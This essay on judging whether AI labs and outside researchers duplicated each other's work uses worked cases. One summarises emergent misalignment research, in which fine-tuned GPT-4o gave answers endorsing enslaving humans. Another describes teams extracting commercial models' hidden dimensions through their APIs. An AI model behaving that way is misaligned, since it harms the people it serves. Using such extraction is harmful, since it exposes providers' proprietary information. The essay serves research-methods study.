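# Detecting Duplicated Work Between AI Labs and Outside Safety Researchers After the Fact

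## What has to be shown before work counts as duplicated

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), employ researchers who study how to make those models safe. Outside researchers, who work at universities, at nonprofits or independently, study many of the same problems without access to the labs' internal findings. Sometimes a lab and an outside team duplicate work, meaning that they reach substantially the same result without either using the other's work. This usually comes to light only when one side publishes or talks about its result, and someone then has to reconstruct what happened from incomplete evidence.

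In a hypothetical case, three academics start work in August on probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag when the model is lying. They find that a probe stops working once someone fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on new material), and they publish the following March. That afternoon, an employee of a frontier lab replies on social media that the finding is right and that the lab had it in October. The academics conclude that they have wasted seven months, and other readers conclude that the lab knew about a safety problem and didn't disclose it. Either conclusion may be correct, but the reply alone supports neither, because it combines several claims that need different evidence.

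Saying that a lab "had" a result could mean that it ran the same experiment on several models and understood why the probe failed, or only that one engineer saw a probe fail once, mentioned it to colleagues and moved on. To judge whether the lab's result is the same as the paper's, an assessor needs a description of it detailed enough to compare the two.

The next question is whether the two projects overlapped in time. If the lab reached its result in October, the academics were two months into their project, so the two periods of work probably overlapped. Had the lab finished a year earlier, its work would have preceded theirs entirely. Researchers call overlapping projects concurrent work, whether or not the groups knew of each other. Duplication does not require overlap. The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, counted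 as "multiples" both near-simultaneous discoveries and those in which a scientist unknowingly repeated a discovery someone else had made years before.

Independence is a separate matter. Two groups are independent if each had the idea and the result before hearing of them from the other. One of the academics may have heard about the failing probes from a lab employee at a September workshop. Or the lab may have picked up the idea from a talk the academics gave, in which case "we had it in October" is true but the lab did not discover it independently.

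A case can count as duplication even if nobody could have told the academics about the earlier result in time. Whether someone could have told them affects how much of their effort was avoidable, meaning effort they would have spent on something else had they known. The earlier result came in October, after the academics had already spent August and September on the work, so at most five months were avoidable. The figure may be lower, because they might have carried on anyway, since a public demonstration has uses that a private one lacks.

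Merton gave a more general reason not to assume that duplicated work is wasted. He allowed that a second effort may be wasteful when the problem is routine and anyone who works on it seriously will solve it. On harder problems, he argued, several attempts raise the chance that somebody succeeds, and a repeated discovery helps to confirm the finding and get it noticed. He also objected to the assumption that a discovery enters public science simply because someone has made it. That objection clearly applies to a held result, one that a lab has reached but not made public, because the outside team's version may be the only one that other people can use.

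### Independent work and its lookalikes

A second paper with the same finding is not necessarily a duplicate. In a replication, the second group repeats the work to test a result it already knows. In a follow-up, it extends a public result. In copying, it presents someone else's result as its own. In all three cases the second group knew the first group's result, but the finished papers can look much like two independent ones. Dates are often more useful than similarity for telling these cases apart from independent work.

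Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is an unusually clean example. Its journals require scientists to deposit a finished structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the deposit confidential, usually for two to six months, and then releases it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the deposit and release dates to identify races between teams. Team A "scoops" team B if A's structure is released before B's but after B has deposited its own. B had therefore finished before it could see A's structure.

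One of Hill and Stein's pairs illustrates the rule. A team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of a protein complex on March 27, 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited a nearly identical one on April 3. The archive kept the Irvine structure confidential until June 19, eleven weeks after Leiden's deposit, so Leiden could not have read it there before filing its own. Hill and Stein still say only that Leiden was "likely" unaware of its competitor's progress. They are right to be cautious, because Leiden could have heard about the work through gossip.

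Teams that replicate or extend a public structure fail this test, since they deposit after the release. So do teams that had begun their experiments but learned of a rival's result before finishing. Hill and Stein, who looked at this second group separately, found that these teams took 1.4 years longer than teams scooped after deposit to get from collecting their data to depositing a structure. They also tended to broaden their papers and draw on the rival's findings, so projects that had begun independently were no longer independent by the end. In mixed cases like these, the date that matters is when the later group had the central result, because its starting date is too early to settle the question and its publication date is too late.

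No comparable archive covers AI safety research, so the assessor faces a verification problem. Hill and Stein summarise the argument of the economists Dasgupta and David that a team that comes second cannot credibly prove it would have finished without the first team's paper. The lab in the invented case has this problem whatever it did in October, because it went public second.

### Four situations and the evidence they leave

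Much of the evidence for dating AI research comes from how the field publishes. Authors usually post a preprint, a manuscript put on a public server with a date stamp before other researchers have reviewed and approved it. Many also submit the paper to a conference, whose organisers accept or reject it after some months of this peer review, so the official publication date can be half a year or more after the work was finished.

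How much of this an outsider can use depends on which side disclosed what.

| Situation | What an outsider can examine | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides published | Both papers, preprint and submission dates, code histories, acknowledgements | Private contact between the groups |
| The lab held its result and disclosed it later | The outside paper and the lab's later account of its own work | The date of the lab's work, unless the lab produces records or someone elsewhere saw the result |
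| The lab never disclosed its result | The outside paper, sometimes with a remark from lab staff | The content of the lab's result, and often its existence |
| The outside team abandoned its project and left no paper | The lab's paper | The team's drafts, code and notes, unless a member comes forward |

A lab employee who responds to an outside paper by saying only "we had it in October" has revealed that a result exists but has not disclosed it, because nobody can yet compare it with anything. Most results that a lab never discloses will not get even this kind of mention, since an employee has to see the outside paper, recognise the finding and feel free to comment.

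History has a few cases of this kind, which came to light by luck. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, drawing on Merton, gives the example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Historians can recognise the repetition because Cavendish's papers survived. A lab's internal messages and experiment logs may not survive, and even if they do, outsiders have no right to read them.

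Duplicated work can also go unseen because a team that sees its result in somebody else's paper may decide that its own is no longer worth writing up. A search of the literature then finds only one paper. Hill and Stein could observe some of these abandoned projects because the archive releases every deposit after a year, whether or not a paper appears. About 15 percent of the scooped projects in their data did not lead to a publication, so a search of journals would have missed them. Those teams had already finished the work, and teams that give up halfway leave less evidence. The figure should not be applied to AI safety, where nobody has to deposit anything. Merton noticed the same gap in the historical lists of multiple discoveries, which name the scientists who succeeded. Usually nobody knows how many others were working on the problem.

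Most known cases of duplication are ones where both sides eventually disclosed their work, so a lack of known cases on a topic is weak evidence that the work there was distinct.

### Why labs leave results unpublished

Labs often hold results back for ordinary reasons rather than to conceal them. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, posts informal research notes. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the team explains that some items are early work on which it expects to publish more, and others are minor points it wants to share "since we're unlikely to ever write a paper about them". It asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) and the June 2026 issue open with the same wording, so this is a settled practice.

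The preface is direct evidence that a lab team has results it considers worth knowing but not worth a paper. It is only indirect evidence about results that never reach the notes. But notes also take time to write, so the team probably has some results it doesn't consider worth a note either.

In the May 2023 issue, which Anthropic dates to May 24, the team mentions several improvised experiments on superposition, the way a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons. The team says that some gave interesting but inconclusive results, but it gives no details, so an outside researcher could have repeated every one of them without knowing it. The team also welcomes a post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda on attribution patching, a fast method for estimating which parts of a model matter to its output. Nanda had developed the method with several members of the team "a while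 back" and had only now written it up. Anyone who invented it in the interval would have duplicated his work, even though nobody was hiding it.

The online essay *On closed-door AI safety research* takes a similar view of the field at large. It argues that time costs and the incremental nature of many improvements likely explain most unpublished safety research, though labs may also have incentives to hold back important findings. This is a judgement rather than a count of cases, but it is a sensible starting point. If a lab published nothing about a result before an outside paper appeared, that is poor evidence either that the lab lacked the result or that it suppressed it.

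Informal notes can also help show whether a later group could have been told about the work in time. In May 2023 Anthropic announced that it was concentrating on dictionary learning, a technique for separating the concepts that superposition mixes together, and was building the infrastructure for a large-scale study. It did not yet have a result it found persuasive. An outside team that began the same project that June could have known it was duplicating Anthropic's work. The announcement also credits Sharkey and colleagues, who had already explored the approach and had sent the lab comments. That exchange presumably helped both groups, but a reviewer would need to check what they shared before calling their later overlapping results independent.

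### The evidence grades

A suspected case receives one of four grades, based on whether the results are the same, when the work was done, and whether it was done independently. The weakest of these three elements sets the grade, so a perfect match between two results does not make up for a date that nobody can confirm.

A case is *established* when material from both sides shows the same central result, and each side's version can be dated from documents, logs or files made when the work was done. Someone other than the group that benefits must be able to vouch for the dates. Each group must also have had its result before the other's became available to it, with no known contact that could have passed the idea between them. The Irvine and Leiden deposits come close to the ideal.

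A case is *probable* when the results match and a source independent of the person making the claim corroborates the dates, but a specific gap remains. For example, the lab's log might be private, though an outside collaborator confirms having seen the result at the time. Or the groups might share a former colleague, with no sign that the colleague passed anything on. A team that rediscovers an already public result will rarely rate higher than this, because it has little way of proving that it had not read the earlier paper.

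A case is *possible* when the claim is specific enough to compare with the published result and nothing contradicts it, but only the claimant's word supports its date or independence. A case is *uncheckable* when the claim is too vague to compare with anything or when outsiders can't see any of the evidence. This grade doesn't imply that the claim is false, since many true claims about internal work will receive it.

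If the evidence shows that one group used the other's result, the case is a replication, a follow-up or a copy, and gets no grade.

The invented case is uncheckable if the assessor has only the employee's reply. It becomes possible if the employee describes which models the lab tested and how the probes failed. It becomes at least probable if the lab then shows its October experiment log to someone with no stake in the outcome, who confirms both the date and the match. To go further, the assessor would also need dated records from the academics and some account of who spoke to whom at the September workshop.

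## Deciding whether two results are the same

A research paper usually makes several claims, and two papers may share only one of them, so an assessor should compare claims rather than whole papers. The first step is to list each paper's claims as short statements, each of which could be false even if the others were true. Suppose the academics in the invented probe case also showed that retraining the probe on a few hundred new examples repairs it. "Fine-tuning breaks the probe" and "retraining repairs it" are separate claims, and a lab that "had it in October" may have had only the first.

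The list should mark which claims each paper is mainly about. The economist Don Patinkin insisted on a similar distinction after studying John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* and the economists who had supposedly discovered its contents at the same time. According to Bikard (2013), *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, Patinkin accepted that others had anticipated elements of the theory, but those elements were typically not identical to Keynes's and were not the others' central message. Similarly, a remark in a lab's appendix that matches the main claim of an outside paper is close to a duplicate but not one.

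Each pair of claims that look alike then needs four comparisons: the question, the method, the findings and the conditions. In AI research, the conditions are mainly the model, the training data and the scale. A rough score is enough, with 2 for "the same", 1 for "partly the same" and 0 for "different".

Adding the four scores together would be a mistake. Two groups that ask the same question with the same method on the same model and get opposite answers would score 6 out of 8, more than many real duplicates. The findings have to match, and the questions should at least overlap. Two results can still match if their methods differ, and the difference makes the shared finding more credible. A difference in conditions matters only if there is reason to think the finding depends on them.

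Two results can also use the same method to answer different questions. *All roads lead to Rome* (2024) compares two discoveries that scientists made simultaneously and independently. One is a way of inferring the structure of biological populations from genetic data. The other is latent Dirichlet allocation, a way of finding the topics in a collection of documents. The statistical models behind them are essentially the same, but an assessor who compared only the questions would miss this. The two discoveries are duplicates if the claim at issue is "this model recovers hidden groups from mixed data", but not if it is "this population has three ancestral groups".

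To measure the overlap between two whole papers, the assessor can divide the number of central claims they share by the number of distinct central claims in the two together. If one paper has five central claims, the other has three and they share two, the overlap is 2 out of 6, or a third. Reporting the shared fraction of each paper's claims is also useful. Here it is two-fifths for the first paper and two-thirds for the second, so the second paper's authors have more reason to feel that somebody else had done their work.

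### How finely to describe a result

All of these scores depend on how specifically the assessor words the claims. The academics' finding probably duplicates a good many papers if it is worded as "lie-detecting probes are fragile", but it is unlikely ever to be duplicated if it is worded as "a probe on the twentieth layer of this particular model loses 31 points of accuracy after 500 steps of fine-tuning".

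Historians and economists argued for decades about when two results are the same, mostly over a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had supposedly made independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the list in 1922, taking their cases from histories of science and giving no criteria for what counted as the same. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard recalls that critics pilloried the list for its imprecision. The economist Jacob Schmookler, whom Bikard quotes in his thesis, complained that the inventions grouped under many entries shared only a name. The electric telegraphs of Henry, Morse, Steinheil, and Cooke and Wheatstone, for example, were different machines.

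Critics could go too far the other way, by finding differences between results that should count as the same. The historian Yehuda Elkana argued that the supposed co-discoverers of the conservation of energy had given different answers to different problems, and that their work looks identical only in hindsight. He may well have been right about that case, but no two independent projects are alike in every respect, so a determined critic can make any duplicate look like two different results by adding detail. The economist Jürg Niehans, who compiled a list of multiple discoveries in economics, called them a fuzzy set and remarked that "the harder one tries to delineate it, the fuzzier it looks".

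The right level of detail for describing a result depends on the purpose. To judge wasted effort, the assessor can ask whether someone who needed the later result could have used the earlier one instead. A developer who wants to know whether to trust a probe after fine-tuning doesn't care which layer it sits on, so the description should leave out the layer. But if the lab had tested only a very small model, the developer would still need the academics' experiment, so the description should include the model's size.

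The assessor should write the claim down at that level before comparing the papers, because afterward it is too easy to choose wording that gives the desired answer. A lab employee who wants credit for an internal result benefits from a coarse description, while researchers defending the novelty of their paper benefit from a fine one.

Three immunology papers, published by American teams in 2003, are an example of a good match. They studied CD8 T cells, which kill infected cells, and the CD4 "helper" T cells that sometimes assist them. Scientists already knew that CD8 cells need this help in some circumstances, but not which ones. All three teams found in mice that CD8 cells can respond to a first infection without help, but that cells that developed without it respond poorly to the same infection later. The central claim is the same, because someone who wanted to know whether CD8 memory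 needs CD4 help could have used any of the three papers. The papers differ in what they report about when the help is needed. Janssen and colleagues reported that it has to be present during the first exposure and not afterwards, and Shedlock and colleagues likewise found that removing the helper cells during the second infection made little difference. Sun and colleagues' abstract instead describes how mice without helper cells gradually lose their protection, so only two of the papers clearly make the claim about timing.

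### What citations can show

Reading papers this closely is slow, and researchers who study simultaneous discovery want thousands of cases. Bikard took the immunology example from a list he built automatically, relying on the judgement of scientists who later used the work. The sociologist Susan Cozzens had studied the discovery of the opiate receptor, for which four teams shared the credit. She found that scientists who regarded the teams' papers as one discovery tended to cite them together. Later authors who repeatedly cite the same two papers in one parenthesis are presumably citing both for the same point.

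In the version in his thesis, Bikard started with 42,106 articles that 15 leading journals published between 2000 and 2010. He extracted the papers these articles cited and looked for pairs.

| Requirement, applied in order | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| At least one article cites both papers | 17,050,914 |
| The two papers came out no more than one calendar year apart | 3,838,265 |
| They have no author in common | 3,540,463 |
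| Each has at least five citations in the sample | 449,417 |
| More than half of the articles that cite either paper cite both | 2,320 |
| A program can read the text of at least three articles that cite both | 1,825 |
| Every one of those articles cites the two side by side | 720 |

The requirement that removes the most plausible-looking pairs is the one about shared citations. It uses a standard measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, which divides the number of articles citing both papers by the number citing at least one:

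J = both / (cites A + cites B − both)

If 60 articles cite paper A, 50 cite paper B and 40 of these cite both, the index is 40 / (60 + 50 − 40), or 0.57, and the pair passes Bikard's threshold. The average among the 449,417 pairs was only 0.073. Bikard chose a high threshold because he preferred missing real cases to including false ones, and he certainly missed some. Of the 510 articles that cited any of the opiate receptor papers, 269 cited only one team and the other 47 percent credited more than one, so this textbook simultaneous discovery falls just short of the threshold.

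The surviving pairs look like duplicates. On average their papers appeared 1.8 months apart, although the rules allowed much longer gaps, and 267 of the 720 pairs appeared in the same issue of the same journal. Bikard also asked ten randomly chosen discoverers to describe how they had made their discovery. Nine mentioned the other team's paper unprompted. When asked why he hadn't mentioned it, the tenth said angrily that the idea was his and that someone had stolen it. Other interviews revealed more accusations of theft, as well as pairs in which the teams had used different animals or interpreted their results differently. So the method provides good evidence that a field treats two papers as the same discovery, but much weaker evidence that the teams worked independently.

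*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) presents a later version and a public dataset of 10,927 pairs. The dataset gives four measures for each pair: how often later papers cite the two together, how similar their texts are, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back. Users can set their own threshold for what counts as a twin. This improves on a plain yes or no, since earlier disputes arose largely because people drew the line in different places.

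Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2026), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, use citations differently. They train a neural network to map 55 million papers published between 1893 and 2019, placing papers with similar citation links close together. *Have you published a disruptive paper?*, in Physics World, explains that each paper gets two positions, one for the work it builds on and the other for the research it inspires. The map is mainly for measuring how disruptive a paper was, which Kim and colleagues take to be the distance between its two positions, but it can also be used to find twins. If two papers inspired the same later research, their second positions will be close together, so they look for each paper's nearest neighbour. The two papers don't have to be cited in the same parenthesis, or even in the same reference list.

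But a paper's nearest neighbour may come from the same group. Kim and colleagues point out that discoveries are often split across several papers, and two papers from one group could be cited in much the same way as papers from two groups that never met. A program can remove most of these pairs by discarding any with a shared author, as Bikard's did with 297,802 pairs. But checking names won't show whether a member of one team heard the other team's talk, so the pairs that either method finds are best treated as candidates for somebody to read.

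These two methods depend on citations in later papers, so they are of little use for the cases that prompt most disputes in AI safety. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that Bikard's program can identify a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. Two papers published this spring may not meet those conditions for years, and a result that a lab never published cannot meet them.

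Comparing the texts themselves avoids the wait. In *The survival of scientific stylization*, Shu and Pan (2023) turned more than 58 million papers into numerical representations of their content and measured how unusual each one was by its distance from the five most similar papers of the same year and field. The same calculation would give an assessor a short list of possible duplicates on the day a paper appears. But papers with similar wording can report different findings. A paper reporting that probes survive fine-tuning would probably be close to one reporting that they don't.

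A language model can also draft the lists of claims and propose matches between them. Its verdict should carry little weight until someone has tested the same model and instructions on pairs whose status experts have already settled. That test should include papers on the same question with opposite findings, and replications that look like independent work, because judging by general similarity will give wrong answers on those pairs. The assessor should also run each comparison at more than one level of detail. If the verdict changes with the wording, a human reader still has to decide whether the results are the same.

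### A worked case: two papers on emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues describe finding it by coincidence. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code and not tell the user about the flaws. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100 when the team asked. It refused a request for a napalm recipe, so they tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. The answers included taking expired medication, enslaving humans and killing one's husband.

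Two papers from 2025 then looked for the cause inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) came from OpenAI in June. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* came from Soligo, Turner and colleagues, a team outside OpenAI. Wang and colleagues call the second paper one of several "concurrent works" that "corroborate our findings", and summarise it in enough detail to compare the two.

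OpenAI's team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Each feature corresponds to a direction, a pattern of activity that researchers can add or subtract while the model runs. From 2.1 million features, the team picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data. They added each one to the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest is also active on the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

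According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues used a shorter method. They recorded a fine-tuned model's activity when it gave aligned answers and when it gave misaligned ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a single direction. Adding this direction to an aligned model made the model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

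Both papers support the claim that one direction inside a model can increase or reduce emergent misalignment, even in models that learned it from different data.

| | Wang and colleagues | Soligo, Turner and colleagues | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What inside the model produces emergent misalignment? | The same | 2 |
| Method | Find features that grew during fine-tuning, then add or subtract them | Average the difference between good and bad answers, then add or remove it | 1 |
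| Finding | A direction turns misalignment up or down across differently trained models | The same | 2 |
| Conditions | GPT-4o, fine-tuned on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields | A model similar to the small ones in a related paper by Turner and colleagues | 1 |

Turner and colleagues worked with models as small as half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes the training sets they released, which contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. OpenAI's fields included health and personal finance, so the data overlap in subject, but the models are very different.

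Later work suggests that the difference in models isn't important. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied the sparse autoencoder approach to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They again found features linked to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and could use single features to cause misalignment or largely reverse it. If OpenAI's finding also holds in open models, then Soligo and colleagues' result shouldn't be considered different just because they didn't use GPT-4o.

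The papers are less alike as wholes. OpenAI's introduction makes three main claims: emergent misalignment occurs in many settings, persona features control it, and developers can detect and reverse it. To support the first, Wang and colleagues show that emergent misalignment also arises in models without safety training and through reinforcement learning, in which the model gets only a score for each answer. To support the third, they report that training on about 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned model almost back to normal. They also found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, a level at which their tests of the model's behaviour showed no problem. Their summary of Soligo and colleagues' paper includes none of these findings.

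That summary also lists three main findings for the other paper. Soligo and colleagues found the general direction and separate directions for specific kinds of misbehaviour. They also observed that different add-ons, small components that some fine-tuning methods train instead of the model's own weights, may specialise in different kinds. The two papers therefore share one of five distinct claims, an overlap of one-fifth. The overlap rises to two-fifths if the assessor gives OpenAI a fourth central claim, that different features produce different kinds of misbehaviour, and counts it as matching the specific directions. An assessor making a real decision should draw up the second list from Soligo and colleagues' own text, since a rival summarising their paper tends to emphasise the points relevant to its own work.

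A researcher who only wanted to know whether a single direction controls emergent misalignment could have used either paper. One who wanted to know what the direction represents, or how to build an early warning from it, would have needed OpenAI's. The two groups reached the same central result, but neither paper made the other redundant.

Some of the resemblance comes from earlier work that both groups used. Both took the phenomenon of emergent misalignment from Betley and colleagues. OpenAI also took its 44 test questions from that work, and Turner and colleagues took their grading method from it. Earlier public research had also shown that a single direction can control whether a model refuses a request. Once emergent misalignment was public, looking for a direction that controls it was an obvious next step, and two groups could easily have taken it without any contact.

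A shared starting point is also enough to explain why other parts of OpenAI's paper cover the same subjects as other groups' work. In a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, which the research organisation FAR.AI hosts online, a member of the original team presented new datasets that produce the effect and early results on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. OpenAI's paper covers both subjects, Turner and colleagues made new datasets, and Chua and colleagues studied reasoning models. An assessor who compared OpenAI's paper only with Soligo and colleagues' would miss those overlaps, and one who found them all might suspect that the groups had been copying each other.

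An assessor should therefore exclude whatever both groups inherited before scoring the match. Here that means excluding the phenomenon, the test questions and the general idea of searching for a direction. That leaves the finding that such a direction exists for emergent misalignment and works across differently trained models. Neither group could have got this from Betley and colleagues, so the assessor should check when each group found it and whether they did so independently. Wang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues' paper when explaining why they expected such a direction, and again when discussing related work. They must have known of the paper when they finished that version of the text, but authors often add citations late, so this doesn't show whether they knew of it when they ran their experiments.

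## Dating the work from public traces

A publication date gives only the latest time by which a result existed. The academics in the invented probe case published in March, but they may have seen their first probe fail in September and spent the months between on checks and writing. To date the finding more closely, an assessor also needs a date before which nobody could have made it. Further evidence can then narrow the range between the two dates.

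Suppose the academics tested a model released on September 10 and uploaded the failed probes to a public site on November 20. They must have made their finding on that model between those dates, even if they never say when. A project can begin before the model's release, as this one did in August, so its start needs its own range of dates.

Brackets also show when nobody can tell which of two results came first. A group can be shown to have come first only if the latest possible date for its finding is before the earliest possible date for the other group's. The lab says it had the result in October. Even if a reliable record confirmed this, either group could have been first, because October falls inside the academics' bracket.

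### Who sets each date

A date is more useful if the person who benefits from it could not have chosen it.

| Trace | What it shows | Who sets the date | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint version | The claims in that version existed by then | The preprint server | The authors may have added the relevant claim in a later version |
| Conference submission | A full draft existed by the deadline | The conference's submission system | The draft may lack results that the published paper contains |
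| Code commit | A particular piece of code existed by then | Usually the author's own computer | Authors can alter the date, or upload a finished project all at once |
| Uploaded model or dataset | The files existed by then | The hosting site | The uploader may have kept the files private at first, or replaced them later |
| Forum post | The author had made the post public by then | The forum | The author can often edit the text while the displayed date stays the same |
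| Release of the model tested | Any experiment on that model came later | The model's developer | Staff and invited testers may have had the model early |

Preprint servers usually keep every version of a paper and date each one. A link to the paper normally opens the newest version, but people tend to cite the date of the oldest, so a claim added in a revision can easily be dated months too early. The assessor should find the earliest version that contains the claim at issue. Each version's date is when it was submitted, and readers may not see it until a day or more later, which matters if the question is whether a rival could have read the paper in time.

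A conference submission can move the latest possible date for the work several months earlier. Many machine-learning conferences manage their reviewing through the website OpenReview. ICLR, one of the largest, makes submissions public there during review, while NeurIPS and ICML, the other two large general conferences, mostly show only the papers they accept. An accepted paper must have existed as a full draft by the submission deadline, even if outsiders can't read the original submission. The authors may have added experiments during review, though, so the deadline doesn't date every result in the final paper.

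Code histories look more precise than they are. Git, the software most researchers use to track changes, takes the date of each saved change from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. Innocent gaps are probably more common than forgery. A team may work in a private repository for a year and then publish a clean copy with the paper, so the public history begins on release day. A copy that someone else made at the time is better evidence because the team cannot change it. Similarly, a web archive's copy of a forum post preserves the text as it was on the day of capture.

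The model's release date is the only trace in the table that gives an earliest date for the experiment. The idea may be older, since the researchers may have tried it on an earlier model first. They should name the exact version they tested, because companies often replace a model but keep its product name. A model's retirement can also give a latest date, because most people can't run experiments on it afterward.

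These traces are public, so they reveal little about a result that a lab kept to itself. Private timestamps and cryptographic commitments, which fix a file's contents without revealing them, need different checks.

### Two papers on commercial model interfaces

In March 2024 two teams reported that the interfaces through which companies sell access to their language models reveal facts about the models' architecture, mainly the hidden dimension, a measure of a model's internal width. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities, wrote *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, all at the University of Southern California, wrote *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

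Carlini and colleagues posted their first version on March 11. Finlayson and colleagues posted theirs on March 14 and a second version the next day. Carlini's team was three days ahead by first posting and more than two months ahead by formal publication, because its paper appeared in the proceedings of ICML, held from July 21 to 27, and Finlayson's team published at COLM, a conference on language models, in October. Neither gap is strong evidence of when the teams did the work.

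The versions also show when each team began to mention the other. Finlayson and colleagues' first version already had a section called "Simultaneous discovery" comparing the two approaches. They could have written it in the three days after Carlini's paper appeared. Their reference list shows that they consulted a web page on March 12, so they were still working on the manuscript then.

The first version of Carlini and colleagues' *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* does not mention Finlayson's team in its discussion of related work or its main technical sections. The second version, from July 9, cites the team's paper as "concurrent work" that found the same vulnerability. Someone who read only the latest versions of the two papers would see that each team cites the other, and might suspect that they had been in touch before publishing. The early versions fit a simpler explanation,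 that each team learned of the other's work from its preprint.

Carlini and colleagues also moved several methods from the body of the paper to appendices between March and July, and changed a plus sign to a minus in one equation. A reader who wants to know exactly what the team had worked out by March 11 therefore needs the March text.

The paper *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) has a blog post of the same name that gives a timeline of the work. The researchers had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial language models. They built a working demonstration in November and notified the affected companies in December. After a 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its interface, and OpenAI followed on March 3. If the full 90 days had passed by March 3, the researchers had notified both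 companies by December 4.

This timeline is the team's own account, but other traces support parts of it. Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models that were available on January 1, 2024. OpenAI released one of them on November 6, 2023, so the team could not have tested it earlier without special access. OpenAI withdrew two others, ada and babbage, from public use on January 4, which suggests that the team tested them before then. However, the team may still have had access after that date, because OpenAI had given it permission for the experiments and one of its members worked there. ICML's deadline for full papers was February 1, so a complete draft existed by then.

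Finlayson's team left fewer traces of its early work. The team reports in a footnote that it queried OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo between February 1 and 19. It names version 0125, which OpenAI had announced on January 25, so the dates are at least possible. The team also cites a 2023 paper by Finlayson and others on how models choose their next word. That paper relies on the same mathematical property of language models, so the team could have reached the discovery from Finlayson's earlier work.

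According to the footnote, the queries ended three weeks before Carlini's paper appeared. Finlayson and colleagues wrote the footnote themselves, but OpenAI's interface change of March 3 provides an outside check on that date. Their main experiment used nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they collected through the combination of features that OpenAI then restricted. They estimated that this method cost about $2,700 for a model of this kind, and that the method that still worked after the change would have cost about $16,000. It is hard to believe that they read Carlini's paper on March 11 and then designed, ran and wrote up the experiment by March 14. The date of the interface change comes from Carlini's team, which had no reason to help its rivals prove their independence.

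| Date | Carlini and colleagues | Finlayson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Have the basic idea | |
| October 2023 | See that it applies to commercial models | |
| November 2023 | Build a working demonstration | |
| December 2023 | Notify companies | |
| February 1, 2024 | Have a full draft, given ICML's deadline | Begin querying GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| February 19 | Are waiting for companies to respond | Finish the queries |
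| March 3 | OpenAI restricts its interface in response to their notice | |
| March 11 | Post their first version | |
| March 12 | | Are still editing their manuscript |
| March 14 | | Post their first version, which discusses Carlini's paper |
| July 9 | Post their second version, which cites Finlayson's paper | |

The documented overlap runs from February 1 to March 11, just under six weeks. The true overlap was probably longer, since Finlayson's team must have planned its queries before making them. Carlini's team very likely had the result at least two months before Finlayson's team did. For most of the time between the two discoveries, Carlini's team and the companies it had notified knew the result, but Finlayson's team had no public way to learn of it.

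The two teams' figures can't be compared because Carlini's team withheld the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request, although OpenAI confirmed that the team had found the right one. Finlayson and colleagues measured a value between 4,600 and 4,650, then guessed that errors had inflated it and that the true figure was 4,096. But both teams' work clearly supports the claim that outsiders can recover the dimension through the interface, and Finlayson and colleagues identify one of their algorithms as the counterpart of one in Carlini's paper. The teams had no known contact, so the case is an established duplication for that shared claim.

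### What conference deadlines settle

Conferences have rules that protect authors from rejection for failing to beat or discuss a paper that came out as they were finishing their own. Authors sometimes cite these rules as if they proved that the work was independent.

In its 2024 call for papers, NeurIPS said it would generally treat work as contemporaneous if it had appeared online within two months of submission. For 2025 it switched to a fixed date, March 1, about two and a half months before the deadline. In its reviewer guide for 2025, ICLR used a four-month window, counted from a paper's publication at a peer-reviewed venue. It also excused authors for not knowing about work available only as a preprint. Since the windows change from year to year, an assessor should look up the rules for the year of submission.

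Whether Carlini's paper counts as prior work depends on the conference's rule. NeurIPS's 2024 deadline was May 22, so its window for contemporaneous work opened on March 22. If Finlayson and colleagues had submitted their paper there, Carlini's preprint of March 11 would have counted as prior work, even though they had finished their queries before it appeared. If they had waited for ICLR's October 1 deadline, Carlini's paper would have counted as contemporaneous because ICML published it only in July, even though the preprint had been available for more than six months.

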